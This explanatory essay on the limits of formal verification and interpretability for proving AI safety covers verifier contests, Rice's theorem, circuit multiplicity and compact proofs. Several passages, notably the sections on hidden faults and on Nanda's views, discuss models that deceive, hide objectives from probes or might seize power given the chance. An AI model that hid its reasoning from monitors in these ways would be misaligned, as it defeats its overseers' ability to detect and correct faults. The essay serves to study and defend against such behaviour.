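| Aircraft advice (ACAS Xu) | The advice suits the situation | 13,000 | 116 seconds |
| Small vision transformers | The label survives tiny changes to the image | 68,000–76,000 | 100 seconds |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | The label survives small changes to the image | 2.5–3.8 million | 100 seconds |
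| VGGNet16, a large image classifier | The label survives changes to one or more pixels | 138 million | About 20 minutes |

α,β-CROWN answered 3,164 of the questions, or 94%, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Vibecheck, a verifier that two researchers at Stony Brook University created in two months using Anthropic's Claude Code, came second with 3,108. The contest also had a deliberately basic entrant, which attacks the network and then tries to prove the property without splitting into cases. It found 85% as many counterexamples as the winner but only 27% as many proofs. Part of that gap comes from the choice of questions, since some contributors had removed those that basic methods could prove. Even so, a developer who can easily attack a network may be a long way from proving that no attack exists.

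VGGNet16 was the largest network in both years. Companies rarely publish the sizes of their best models, but a model with a trillion parameters would be about 7,000 times as large. Language models also have a different structure. They are transformers, whose attention steps multiply activations together, so fixing each unit as on or off no longer reduces the whole network to a linear formula. The vision transformer questions used networks with only two or three layers because larger ones were too hard to verify. These networks label about 60% of their test images correctly.

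The sentence classifier is less like a chatbot than it sounds. A separate language model first turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and the verifier examines only the small network that takes this list as input. Each proof covers a box of such lists, drawn around known rewordings of one sentence. It doesn't apply to a new rewording whose numbers fall outside the box.

For real language models, researchers verify individual parts. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, examined models including GPT-2 one layer at a time because verifiers "do not scale yet to the full model". They estimated the possible inputs to each layer separately, so their results don't combine into a proof about the whole model. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) carries a guarantee through the first layer of GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters, and into the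 attention step of the second. For input changes of 0.001, its method certified 47.9% of one set of queries about attention, compared with 0.2% for an established method.

### Errors in the verifiers

Verifiers, like other software, contain bugs. The contest gives 10 points for a correct answer and takes away 150 for a wrong one. In 2026 the organisers recorded one wrong or unsupported answer for the winner, 94 for the fourth-place verifier and 955 for the last-place one, after a late bug corrupted its counterexamples. One set of questions contains counterexamples hidden on purpose to catch verifiers that approve false properties.

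Rounding is another source of error. Most verifiers treat a network's arithmetic as exact, but a deployed network rounds at every step, and adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different result. A proof may therefore not hold for the running program when the network is close to violating the property. In 2026 Ladner and colleagues tightened the rules so that a counterexample that works only with some tolerance for rounding can no longer overturn another verifier's proof, though they acknowledge that this does not fully solve the problem.

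The contest does not yet require verifiers to output a proof that a separate program can check, although the organisers want it to. Until it does, anyone who relies on a "verified" result is partly trusting the verifier's developers.

### Properties that nobody can write down

Faster computers and better verifiers would help with all of this, and Vibecheck suggests that AI can help build the verifiers. They would not help the company in section 1, which wanted to show that its model never assists with a dangerous request. A perfect verifier for a model of any size would let the company set X to every prompt up to a million tokens long. But the company would still need P, a rule that a computer can apply to any output to decide whether it helps somebody build a weapon, and there is no agreed rule of this kind.

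A list of banned words would block a history lesson and miss a recipe written in code words. Banning particular passages is precise, but a simple output filter can guarantee that those passages never appear, without verifying the network. The same paragraph on purifying a chemical may be useless to a beginner but exactly what an expert lacked, so no rule that looks only at the text can be right for both.

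The company could use a second AI model as a judge and define P as "the judge scores this output as safe". This is a real specification, but a proof would only show that the judge scores every output as safe, including any that are unsafe. The contest has a small example of the same problem. One of its networks generates a picture of a vehicle at a requested distance, a second network estimates the distance from the picture, and the property is that the estimate stays close to the request. A verifier can prove this without establishing that any picture shows a vehicle at that distance.

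In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) want developers to prove safety properties of advanced AI, and they recognise this difficulty. They write that specifying that a system never does anything that may plausibly harm a human requires formal definitions of harm and causation. Theoretical proposals exist for both, but neither is easy to formalise in general. The specification also needs a mathematical model of the world in which the harm would occur.

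"The model has no hidden objective" is harder still, because it does not fit the form of the statement. P is a condition on outputs, but an objective is part of how a model produces them. Two networks could give identical outputs on every input in X and still work differently inside. To verify the claim directly, researchers would need a definition of "objective" in terms of weights and activations, and they have not agreed on one. They could instead try to prove that the model never takes a forbidden action in any situation, but they would again have to define the forbidden actions, and X would have to include any rare situation that would lead the model to act on its objective.

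### What Rice's theorem rules out

Some critics of interpretability argue that guarantees about advanced AI are mathematically impossible, usually citing *Rice's theorem* (1953). The theorem concerns properties of a program's behavior, rather than its code, that some programs have and others lack. For any such property, no procedure can correctly decide for every possible program whether the program has it.

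The proof is short. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) gives the general version, which for the property "never prints the password" runs as follows:

1. Suppose a checker could decide this for every program.
2. Take any program M and any input w. Write a new program that silently runs M on w and, if M ever finishes, prints the password.
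3. The new program prints the password exactly when M finishes, so the checker would reveal whether M finishes.
4. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can decide this for every program and input, so the checker cannot exist.

Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, apply Rice's theorem to AI and conclude that no procedure can decide whether an arbitrary model is aligned. This is correct for arbitrary programs, but a company needs to know about one model. The theorem does not rule out proving that a particular program has a particular property, as was done for the clipping network.

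It also does not apply to a fixed network with a limited input, because such a network performs a set number of steps and stops. If X is finite, a verifier can in principle run the network on every member and check the outputs, so the question is *decidable*, meaning that some procedure always gives the right answer. For a ReLU network, the question is decidable even when X is a continuous range, because there are only finitely many on-and-off cases.

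The company could complete this check in principle, but in practice it would take too long. There are roughly 10⁹⁴ prompts of twenty tokens, so a machine that checked a trillion trillion of them per second would need about 10⁷⁰ seconds. The universe is about 4 × 10¹⁷ seconds old.

Inputs of unlimited length make the problem harder. *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange, 2024) studies whether any input makes a transformer give a chosen response. This is undecidable for an idealised transformer but decidable when its numbers have a fixed width, as they do in real hardware.

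Verification can still take an extremely long time. Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin (2025) proved in *Transformers are Inherently Succinct* that, under standard assumptions, no procedure can answer such questions for all fixed-precision transformers in less than doubly exponential time, which grows roughly like 2 to the power 2ⁿ, where n is the size of the transformer. They constructed small transformers that can count that high. The shortest input such a network accepts may be too long for any tester to write down. Commercial models have input length limits, which exclude these examples but still leave more prompts than anyone could check.

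### An agent with a memory

An agent can write to files and read them later, so the system to verify is the network together with its memory and the program that runs it repeatedly. A language model that reads text of limited length and uses no randomness can compute only what a machine with a fixed number of internal states can. But in *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, Schuurmans (2023) connected Flan-U-PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, to an external memory and, without changing any weights, made it imitate a universal Turing machine, which can run any program. *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (2024) shows that a model can do the same without external memory if it can keep writing for as long as it needs.

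Rice's theorem does apply to agents with unlimited memory and time. No procedure can decide, for every set of starting instructions, whether such an agent will ever do a given thing. Melo and colleagues propose building AI systems that always stop, but this does not make the question decidable if inputs can be of any size. For example, a program could read a number n, run another program M for n steps, and print the password if M has finished by then. This program always stops, but deciding whether any n makes it print the password requires deciding whether M ever finishes, which is Turing's halting problem.

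Real agents have finite disks, and a developer can limit their steps, which makes the question decidable again. This helps little in practice, because even 1,000 bytes of memory can hold about 10²⁴⁰⁰ different contents. A proof about single replies also may not apply to the agent. A network that provably never writes a certain harmful program in one reply could write it in ten harmless-looking pieces, save each to a file and then run them together.

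Proofs about systems that run indefinitely are nevertheless possible. One group of questions in the contest concerns controllers for simple physical systems. The verifier has to show that every state in a chosen set is safe and is followed by a state that is also in the set. A system that starts in the set therefore stays safe forever. Each state in these questions is two to six numbers, but an agent's state includes every file it can write and everything it might read on the internet, and nobody knows how to describe which of those states are safe.

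## Why an explanation is not a proof of safety

When no proof is available, it is tempting to let an explanation take its place. The reasoning runs like this:

1. The model has behaved well in tests.
2. Researchers have found the mechanism that makes it behave well.
3. The model is therefore safe to deploy.

The conclusion doesn't follow. It needs at least four more premises:

- **Completeness:** nothing else in the network can produce harmful behaviour.
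- **Fidelity:** the explanation correctly describes what the network computes, including on inputs that nobody examined.
- **Control:** when the explanation reveals a mistake, researchers can correct it.
- **No concealment:** nobody has hidden a fault from the methods used to look for it, and neither has the model.

*The Open-Box Fallacy* (Konrad, Adam and colleagues, 2026) argues against making an understanding of a model's internals the decisive condition for deployment. The paper describes such understanding as useful but not necessary, since people can sometimes check a model's outputs independently. It is also not sufficient, since a company can put a well-understood model to the wrong use, with nobody monitoring it. These objections are mostly about institutions, whereas the four premises are about the model and the tools for studying it, so even a perfectly run institution would need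 them.

### A spike in the clipping network

The clipping network from section 3, y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1), never exceeds 1 when x is between 0 and 2. Suppose training had also produced one more unit,

s = ReLU(5 − 10⁷ × |x − 0.5|)

and that the network adds s to its output. (Two further ReLU units can supply the absolute value.) For almost every x, the number inside the brackets is negative and s is zero. In a window 10⁻⁶ wide around x = 0.5, s climbs in a straight line to 5 and drops back to zero. At x = 0.5 the output is therefore 0.5 + 5 = 5.5, and the property "y never exceeds 1.5" is false.

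A researcher who studied this network on a sample of inputs would probably still conclude, with good evidence, that it clips at 1. Switching off the ReLU(x − 1) unit stops the clipping, so that unit causes it. The extra unit outputs zero on nearly every input, so a method that traces active units back from the output would leave it out. Over inputs spread evenly from 0 to 2, the explanation "y equals x up to 1 and stays at 1 after that" accounts for 99.996% of the variance in the output.

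Random testing is unlikely to find the fault either. In the window, y is already about 0.5, so it exceeds 1.5 wherever s is greater than about 1. That stretch is 8 × 10⁻⁷ wide, and one random test has a 4 × 10⁻⁷ chance of landing in it. Running 10,000 tests would find the fault about 0.4% of the time. A tester would need about 7.5 million tests for a 95% chance of finding it.

A verifier can find the network's highest output by checking six points. The output follows a straight line between bends, so the highest output must be at a bend or at an end of the range.

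The explanation "it clips at 1" correctly describes one mechanism in the network, but it doesn't prove the network safe, because a safety property covers every mechanism, including any that nobody has noticed.

### Leftover rules and harmless parts

I built the spike in this example by hand, so it is fair to ask whether training ever produces anything similar.

 

In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small transformers to accept or reject strings of parentheses. Two rules fit the training data equally well, because every training string satisfied both or neither. The first rule accepts a string if it has as many opening as closing parentheses, and the second also requires the parentheses to be properly nested. The researchers then tested the models on strings like ")(", which satisfy only the first rule.

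Some single-layer models followed neither rule on the new strings. They accepted any string that began with "(" and rejected the rest. This shortcut would misclassify half of the invalid familiar strings, but the models were at least 99% accurate on familiar strings, so they cannot have been using it there. Li and colleagues suspect that it comes from a circuit left over from early in training, which the models learned to suppress on familiar strings but not on others. Nobody deliberately put the shortcut in the models, and it had no detectable effect until the inputs changed.

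One way to try to establish completeness, usually called *enumerative safety*, is to list every feature in a model and check that none is dangerous. *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, an early critique of the field, argues that this plan is doomed. A feature that responds to guns could belong to a model that helps people make them or to one that recognises them in photographs. A model's awareness of its own situation, which could help it deceive its testers, may be made up of harmless features for the date, the location and what the user wants. A model can also look up and follow a harmful procedure that was never in the network. A complete list of features would still be useful, but somebody would have to work out what the features can do in combination.

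### Many explanations for one network

An explanation can also be wrong about the mechanism it describes. Researchers check it against the network on a sample of inputs, and more than one explanation may pass that check.

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) counted the possible explanations of networks small enough to search exhaustively. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They looked for every part of the network that computes XOR on its own, and then for every consistent way of reading that part's neurons as logic gates. They found 85 such circuits with an average of 535.8 readings each, or about 45,500 explanations in all. There can be this many because XOR can be computed by different steps. One way is to check that at least one input is 1 but not both, and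 another is to check that the first is 1 and the second isn't, or the reverse. When the hidden layers were widened from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number.

For XOR, the choice between explanations hardly matters, because anyone can check all four combinations of inputs. Méloux and colleagues note that classical mechanics has two formulations that posit different things but predict the same results. Someone who only wants predictions, they say, could be content with either. But a decision to release a model depends on how it behaves on inputs nobody has tested, and there two explanations that have agreed so far may make different predictions.

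In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) asked what this would mean for a company that files an explanation with a regulator. The EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to document the systems' general logic. Using GPT-2 small and the "Mary and John" task from section 2, Mahale varied seven choices that an analyst has to make, such as how to disable a component and how to score the effect, with every setting taken from published work. A fixed program then turned each circuit into a short statement about which layers were responsible and how widely the behaviour was spread.

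Of 15,840 combinations of settings, 7,561 produced a statement, and two statements picked at random disagreed 73.2% of the time. The most common statement (41.1%) was that the behaviour came from early layers, and the second most common (28.5%) was that it came from late layers.

Some of this disagreement comes only from differences in circuit size, since the settings produced circuits with 10 to 10,000 connections. But when Mahale compared circuits of equal size and looked only at the layers, 27.1% of pairs still disagreed. The figure for random circuits of the same sizes was 38.2%, so the method detects something about the network, but not enough for two auditors to rely on reaching the same conclusion. These results come from one small model and one task.

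Circuits that look different may do the same thing. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) extracted 75 circuits from five models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. The task was to continue a repeated sequence, such as by producing D after "A B C D … A B C". The circuits for common and rare tokens had different connections, but connections found with one kind of token also helped with the others. In every model except the smallest, a shared core achieved at least 99% of the circuits' performance.

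That is reassuring, but Mahale's result still stands. Mahale also compared what the circuits did and found almost no agreement beyond chance (0.015 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The results probably differ because Bayat Makou and colleagues changed the inputs and kept the method, while Mahale changed the method. An analyst who has run one method once cannot tell which of these results applies to their own circuit.

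Even a circuit's fidelity score depends on how it is measured. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that a circuit's accuracy could look up to 85 percentage points higher when they kept every outgoing connection of the selected components, as many studies do, than when they kept only the connections the search had selected.

Switching off a component and seeing no change may only show that the model can manage without it on the inputs tested. When Li and colleagues disrupted the parentheses models' attention by making it spread evenly over all earlier symbols, accuracy on familiar strings fell by only 0.6% on average. The effect on unfamiliar strings was substantial, and it was only weakly correlated with the effect on familiar ones, at 0.24.

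### Finding a mistake without being able to correct it

Suppose a complete and correct explanation shows that a model is about to make a mistake. The company can block the output or withdraw the model, but the explanation doesn't give it the ability to correct the mistake inside the model and keep the model running.

Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability without actionability*, tested this on medical triage, which means picking out patients who need urgent help. Physicians had judged 144 of the 400 short test cases hazardous and 256 harmless. A physician wrote half of the cases, and the other half were real messages about patients on Medicaid, the US public health insurance for people with low incomes. Two models assessed each case. Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct is a general-purpose model, while Steerling-8B routes its computation through 33,732 named medical concepts that people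 can adjust. A program searched the answers for phrases such as "call 911" and counted a match as a detected hazard. By this count, Qwen detected 65 of the 144 hazards (45.1%) and Steerling detected 51 (35.4%).

The researchers then trained a probe on Qwen's activations. It ranked a random hazardous case above a random harmless one 98.2% of the time. Subtracting 45.1 from 98.2 gives the study's main figure, a gap of 53 percentage points between what the activations contained and what the model wrote.

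Next they tried to close the gap by changing the models' activations:

| Intervention | Model | Missed hazards corrected | Detected hazards lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suppress hazard concepts | Steerling | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
| Suppress random concepts | Steerling | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 |
| Raise hazard features in a sparse autoencoder | Qwen | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Add a correction direction at layer 22 | Qwen | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
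| Add a correction direction at layer 23, more strongly | Qwen | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |

(The Steerling rows cover only the cases that the physician wrote.) The researchers computed the correction directions by subtracting Qwen's average activation on hazards it had missed from its average on hazards it had detected. The best result left 76% of the missed hazards uncorrected. At a lower strength, the same direction corrected five cases and lost five, no better than a random direction. Steerling's designers built it so that people could adjust its concepts, but adjusting the relevant concepts worked no better than adjusting irrelevant ones.

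The 53-point figure deserves less weight than these results. It is the difference between a ranking score and a detection rate, which measure different things. The phrase search also missed answers that recommended contacting "the patient's healthcare provider", and a better search raised Qwen's detection rate to 72.9% and cut the gap to 25 points. A probe on the model's earliest layer already scored 0.96, so much of the information may be in the wording of the case. The mix of cases also helps the probe, because the physician wrote 92% of the hazardous cases, while 73% of the harmless ones were real messages. A classifier that only told the two sources apart would score about 0.83.

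The experiments in which corrections failed also have weaknesses. Basu and colleagues trained their autoencoder on only 62,662 activations, all from the same 400 cases, and they acknowledge that a better one might work. Their intervention changed no outputs, even at double strength. They think later layers compensated for it, but it may also never have taken effect. They studied two fairly small models and did not try retraining either. Still, their results agree with *AxBench*, where the probes that were good at detecting concepts were poor at steering towards them.

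Basu and colleagues suggest running the probe as a separate alarm that sends suspicious cases to a person, which requires no control over the model. Control is sometimes easy, as with the refusal mechanism in section 1, where the company could switch refusals on and off. But a developer has to establish control separately for each behaviour.

### Faults that somebody has hidden

A fault can be harder to find if it was hidden deliberately than if it arose by accident. A supplier or employee might plant one, and a model with a hidden objective might behave in ways that protect that objective. In 2022, Goldwasser and colleagues proved, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that whoever trains a network can plant some faults that no efficient method will detect.

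Developers can also hide a fault from themselves. Suppose a company keeps retraining a model until a probe for deception no longer detects any. This training favours any change that lowers the probe's reading, so the model may stop deceiving, or it may come to represent deception in a form that the probe doesn't pick up. *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* repeats an older warning that training against a tool for reading a model's thoughts also selects for thoughts the tool cannot read.

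A dangerous model may not yet contain a plan that an inspection could find. The same critique quotes Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, who compares a deceptive model with a factory cleaning robot. The robot has no plan for what it would do in a jungle, because it has never been in one. Likewise, a model that has never had a chance to seize power may have no plan for doing so, but might still take the chance if it came. An inspection could therefore be right that the model has no such plan without showing that the model is safe.

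### Nanda's reasons, and the replies

Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind once believed that interpretability was a realistic path to highly reliable safeguards. The argument is appealing. A deceptive AI can write whatever its developers want to read, but faking its internal computations looks much harder. In May 2025 Nanda explained why he had changed his mind. He suggested that "highly reliable" might mean a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe, and doubted that interpretability would get there, for these reasons:

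- The tools miss things. Features overlap, and autoencoders leave a reconstruction error.
- There is no answer key. Nobody knows the true account of what a large model computes, so researchers have to measure their progress by substitutes.
- Models seem to combine some clean structure with a long tail of odd rules of thumb and half-learned special cases. Nanda guessed that deception would be in the clean part, but he wasn't sure.
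- Finding a mechanism for deception would be informative, but failing to find one says little, and nobody knows whether understanding 99% of a model would be enough.
- Most of the best results come from toy models or older language models. Extending them would probably take a lot of work by AI systems, which make mistakes too.
- A capable model might learn to arrange its computations so that the tools cannot read them.

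Nanda thought testing had equally deep problems, and he wanted developers to combine many imperfect methods whose errors differ. He made an exception for a future in which large numbers of AI systems do the research, because he felt unable to predict what they would find. Wiblin was blunter when he introduced their interview, saying that the most ambitious vision of the field is "probably dead".

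One reader proposed avoiding the difficulty of proving an absence by running only the part of a model that researchers understand. If they understood 99.9% of it, they could leave out the rest, along with any deception in it. This is a good idea because researchers wouldn't have to find a fault in order to remove it. In the spike example, deleting the unit s leaves a network that provably never exceeds 1, even if nobody knew the spike was there.

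The difficulty is getting a model that still works. Another reader replied that existing explanations cover perhaps 20–50% of even the small parts of a model they address, and GPT-4 predicted text less well when it ran on an autoencoder's reconstructions (section 2). Nanda accepted the idea in principle, given a strict enough meaning of "understand". But he pointed out that a reconstruction can carry extra information in the exact strengths of its features, and that thousands of rules which each make sense might combine into something nobody foresaw, which would put the dangerous behaviour in the explained 99.9%.

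Another reply was that developers need to know much less. On this view, a nearly aligned model would either help its developers align its successors or deceive them about it, so they only have to learn whether deception is rising or falling from one model to the next. That is far easier than finding every feature, but it requires a detector that works equally well on every generation. If newer models hide deception better, the measured level could fall while the true level rises.

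Other readers thought Nanda had been too favorable to testing. They argued that companies train their models heavily to seem friendly, so a commercial model's internals may be more reliable evidence than its outputs. They also argued that a safe model and a dangerous one could give identical answers on every test, in which case studying those answers further would not distinguish them. Nanda agreed in principle with the point about training. He was less persuaded by a reader who cited a probe for strategic deception with a reported accuracy of 95–99%. He said he would be shocked if probes gave more than 99% confidence on unfamiliar inputs in a new generation of models.

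### Predicting failures that nobody has tested for

An explanation can reveal a failure on an input that nobody thought to test, and this is the best reason to give explanations weight in a safety decision. The spike is hard to find by random testing, but anyone who reads the formula for s will see that something happens when x is close to 0.5, and one test there exposes the fault.

In a comparable study of a commercial model, *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Anthropic researchers Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku determines where to break lines in fixed-width text, even though its input is tokens rather than an image of the page. The model adds up token lengths to keep a running count of characters, estimates the distance to the edge, and uses that estimate to determine whether to start a new line. Using this account, the researchers found character sequences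 that disrupt the count, which they call "visual illusions". These illusions are a good counterexample to the criticism in *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* that the field mostly explains phenomena people have already discovered by other means.

Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, turned the idea into a general method for predicting whether a model's answer is right. One of their tasks asks whether an item's price lies between two limits. Their method works as follows:

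1. On familiar prompts, find where the model stores the intermediate result that it needs for the answer.
2. Give the model an unfamiliar prompt, for example with a lira sign in place of the dollar sign, and record its answer and the activations at that place.
3. Copy those activations into runs on several familiar prompts that the model is known to answer correctly.
4. If the model now gives the recorded answer in those runs too, predict that the answer was right.

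The reasoning is that a model still using its normal method should get the same answer from the intermediate result, whatever else is in the prompt. Across five tasks, this approach improved the average ranking score by 13.84% over earlier methods, including the model's own confidence and probes built without regard to how the model solves the task.

Li and colleagues could also predict which rule a parentheses model would follow on unfamiliar strings by looking at its attention on familiar ones. Models with an attention component that tracked violations of nesting were more likely to apply the nesting rule later. But disrupting some of these components made the models follow the rule more often, which showed that the components had been working against it. A pattern inside a model can therefore be a reliable sign of what the model will do without being the cause. Li and colleagues also had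 hundreds of models to compare and knew the candidate rules in advance, while a company deciding on a release usually has one model and no list of the rules it might follow.

*Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), a study of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, expresses the hope that interpretability could become a "test set for safety", showing whether a model that seems safe in training will stay safe in use. For that, the analysis has to hold on unfamiliar inputs, and the study reports some encouraging signs. Some features from an autoencoder trained only on text also responded to images of the same things, and a feature for security vulnerabilities responded both to general discussion of them and to actual flaws in code. The study calls these observations very preliminary. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) expresses the same hope, but describes detecting models that only seem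 safe in training as still a significant challenge for the field.

The company in section 1 could use its explanation this way. It would work out how the refusal neurons detect a dangerous request, write requests that should get past them, and try those on the model. Any that succeed reveal faults that the company can work on before release and that random testing might never have found. If none succeed, the company has ruled out the weaknesses it predicted from the explanation, but there could still be a spike somewhere else in the network.

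## Attempts to turn understanding into proof

The explanation of the clipping network missed the spike because nobody had to account for the units it left out. A proof must account for them, and researchers have tried several ways to deal with this requirement. *Compact proofs* assume the worst case for whatever an explanation leaves out. *Heuristic explanations* presume that the leftover parts are unrelated until somebody finds a connection. *Guaranteed safe AI* leaves the network unexplained and tries to prove that each action the network outputs is safe.

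### Proving that a small transformer is usually right

*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) uses an explanation of how a network works to prove how often it is right. The network is a one-layer transformer with about 8,300 weights that picks the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. The team trained 151 copies from different random starting points, and the average copy was right 99.92% of the time.

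For each copy they wanted to prove a statement of this form:

*averaged over all possible inputs, the network's accuracy is at least b*

There are 64⁴ inputs, or about 16.8 million, so a computer can try them all. That makes b the exact accuracy, but the proof is very long, and this method would be infeasible for a larger network. At the other extreme, "the accuracy is at least 0%" takes no work to prove but gives no information about the network.

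The useful proofs lie in between. Each consists of a program that computes a number from a network's weights and a mathematical argument that, for any weights, this number never exceeds the network's true accuracy. Running the program on a particular network then proves a lower bound on its accuracy, and the length of the proof is roughly the number of arithmetic operations the program performs.

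To find shorter programs, the researchers worked out how the network does its task. It gives more attention to larger numbers and copies the number that gets the most attention. Each increase of 1 multiplies the attention by about 3.4, so 44 gets about 140 times as much as 40. The order of the numbers hardly matters. Copying is unreliable for numbers below about 7, but this can cause errors only when all four numbers are that small, which happens in about 0.01% of inputs.

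Because attention works by averaging, a proof can skip most inputs. For example, in the input 12, 30, 55, 20, the last number has a special role because the network gives its answer from that position, which leaves 12 and 30 as distractors. Suppose the network correctly answers 55 when both distractors are 12, when both are 30, and on a few similar variations. It must then also answer 55 when there is one of each, because a mixture of two distractors can't interfere more than the worse one does alone. The program therefore needs to check only inputs with at most three different numbers. This proof needs about 4 million times less arithmetic than trying every input, and it guarantees an accuracy of 95.31% for the average copy.

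Even shorter proofs use more of the explanation. For example, the program can treat all numbers well below the largest as a group and assume that the network faces the worst member of the group every time. Gross and colleagues tried 102 strategies in all, including these:

| Proof | Guaranteed accuracy (average of 151 copies) | Arithmetic operations |
|---|---|---|
| Try every input | 99.92% | 140 trillion |
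| Check inputs with at most three different numbers | 95.31% | 34 million |
| Also group the smaller numbers | 70.2% | 2 million |
| The same, with a cruder way of adding up worst cases | 34.9% | 2 million |
| Group the numbers and crudely approximate a minor part of the network | 0.0003% | 2 million |

The minor part in the last row is a shortcut around the attention step. It contributes almost nothing to the network's answers, but a crude bound on it was enough to make the proof fail.

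A guarantee of 95.31% accuracy is an achievement because it covers inputs that nobody ran, but it would not satisfy anyone who needed the network never to fail. It allows up to about 787,000 wrong answers, when the true number is about 13,000, and it doesn't identify which inputs produce them. The company in section 1 needs a bound of 100% on "does not help with a dangerous request", and a definition of accuracy for that task.

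### Small errors that add up

The researchers described in section 2 tested a circuit by removing the normal contributions of everything outside it. Gross and colleagues instead assume that everything outside the explanation takes whatever values would hurt the network's accuracy most.

Suppose 10,000 small errors in a network each add either +1 or −1 to a score. If the signs are unrelated, the total will typically be about 100 in either direction, but if they all agree, it will be 10,000. Anyone who cannot prove that the signs disagree has to allow for 10,000. Proving it may require working out every error, which is the work the explanation was supposed to save.

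This happened even in the tiny transformer. The network's attention to each number comes from multiplying several tables of weights together. In the result, one pattern ("larger numbers get more attention") is about 620 times as strong as the next, so the explanation fits very well. But when Gross and colleagues simplified each table separately and allowed for the worst combination of the resulting errors, their error bound was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, and the accuracy they could guarantee became trivial. They suspect that there is often no short, human-readable reason why such errors don't build up. A commercial model has many more layers in which errors could build up.

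So far the method has been more useful for judging explanations than for certifying networks. Among proofs of the same length, Gross and colleagues got tighter bounds for the copies that fitted the explanation more closely. Comparing bounds therefore offers a way to choose between rival explanations, a serious problem discussed in section 4. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) applied this test to the networks that several teams had disagreed about (section 2). The paper turned each team's explanation into a proof, and its own explanation gave tighter bounds with shorter proofs. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends the same test for any explanation of how a network causes its outputs, since a vague or mistaken explanation will not produce a good bound.

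People wrote all these proofs by hand. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) calls this the key bottleneck for larger models and proposes deriving the proofs from a *crosscoder*, which is similar to a sparse autoencoder but has features shared between layers. The networks with published proofs still do nothing harder than compare numbers or carry out simple algebra.

### Estimates that can be revised

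Gross and colleagues suggest one solution, settling for what errors typically do instead of the worst they could do. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded their work, has been trying to turn this into a general method. A *heuristic explanation* gives an estimate, calculated from the weights, that assumes things are unrelated until someone gives a reason to think otherwise.

Suppose an analysis shows that a model does something catastrophic only when two internal signals are on together, and that each is on for 1 prompt in 10,000. If there is no known connection between the signals, the estimate is 1 catastrophe in 100 million prompts. A company that tested 1,000 prompts would almost certainly see nothing wrong. Then somebody discovers that both signals respond to the same kind of prompt, so the second is on half the time when the first is. The estimate rises to 1 in 20,000, but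 1,000 tests would still have a 95% chance of showing nothing. Neither figure is a proven bound, and the first was far too low, but both estimate how often the model would do something that the company's tests would probably have missed.

ARC judges an explanation by how much surprise it leaves, measured in bits (section 2). Without an explanation, a network answering 100 yes-or-no questions correctly is as surprising as 100 coins all landing heads, which is 100 bits. If an explanation takes 30 bits to state and raises the chance of that result to 1 in 4, only 2 bits of surprise remain, and the total falls to 30 + 2 = 32 bits. The total includes the explanation's length because a list of the answers would otherwise count as a perfect explanation. The list takes 100 bits to state, so the total stays at 100.

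The method's one strict rule is never to assume that unobserved behaviour resembles observed behaviour. The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* illustrates this with the task of estimating an average score for the whole numbers up to 2³⁰, about a billion. A number's score is +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number. Suppose a researcher checks 1,000 numbers and their scores add up to 40. A pollster would estimate the average as 40/1,000, or 0.04. ARC's estimate is 40/2³⁰, which is practically zero, because ARC presumes that the scores are unrelated, so the checked scores don't change its estimate of zero for the rest.

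If that presumption is right, the true average is typically about 0.00003 from zero, so the pollster's error is roughly a thousand times larger. When ARC published the example, nobody had proved that the scores cancel out this well, although mathematicians knew this would follow from the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers.

The rule is aimed at deception. A model that behaves well on every test and badly in one situation nobody has staged will fool anyone who extrapolates from the tests, however many they run. ARC hopes to do better like this:

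1. Watch a model's training and record each new piece of structure as it appears in the weights.
2. Use that structure to improve an estimator, a program that predicts the model's behaviour from its weights.
3. Combine the estimator with a description of the inputs the model will meet, and estimate how often it will cause a catastrophe.
4. Train the model until the estimate is acceptably low.

Section 4 explains why the last step would be reckless with an ordinary probe. The estimator therefore has to stay accurate even when training in effect searches for its mistakes.

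### How far ARC has got

In 2025 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) set itself the more concrete target of outperforming random sampling at understanding a network's outputs (*Competing with sampling*, 2025). ARC conjectures that every type of network has an estimator that uses only the weights and, averaged over random weights, does at least as well as running the network on a comparable number of inputs.

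It has achieved this only for plain networks without attention. The estimator describes the inputs by a few summary statistics, such as their average and spread, and calculates how each layer changes them, through to the output. The result applies only to networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. The methods work for very wide networks but break down as the number of layers grows, according to AIcrowd, which runs a contest with ARC to improve them. The later rounds of the contest have a prize pool of at least $100,000, according to the Alignment Research Center's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*.

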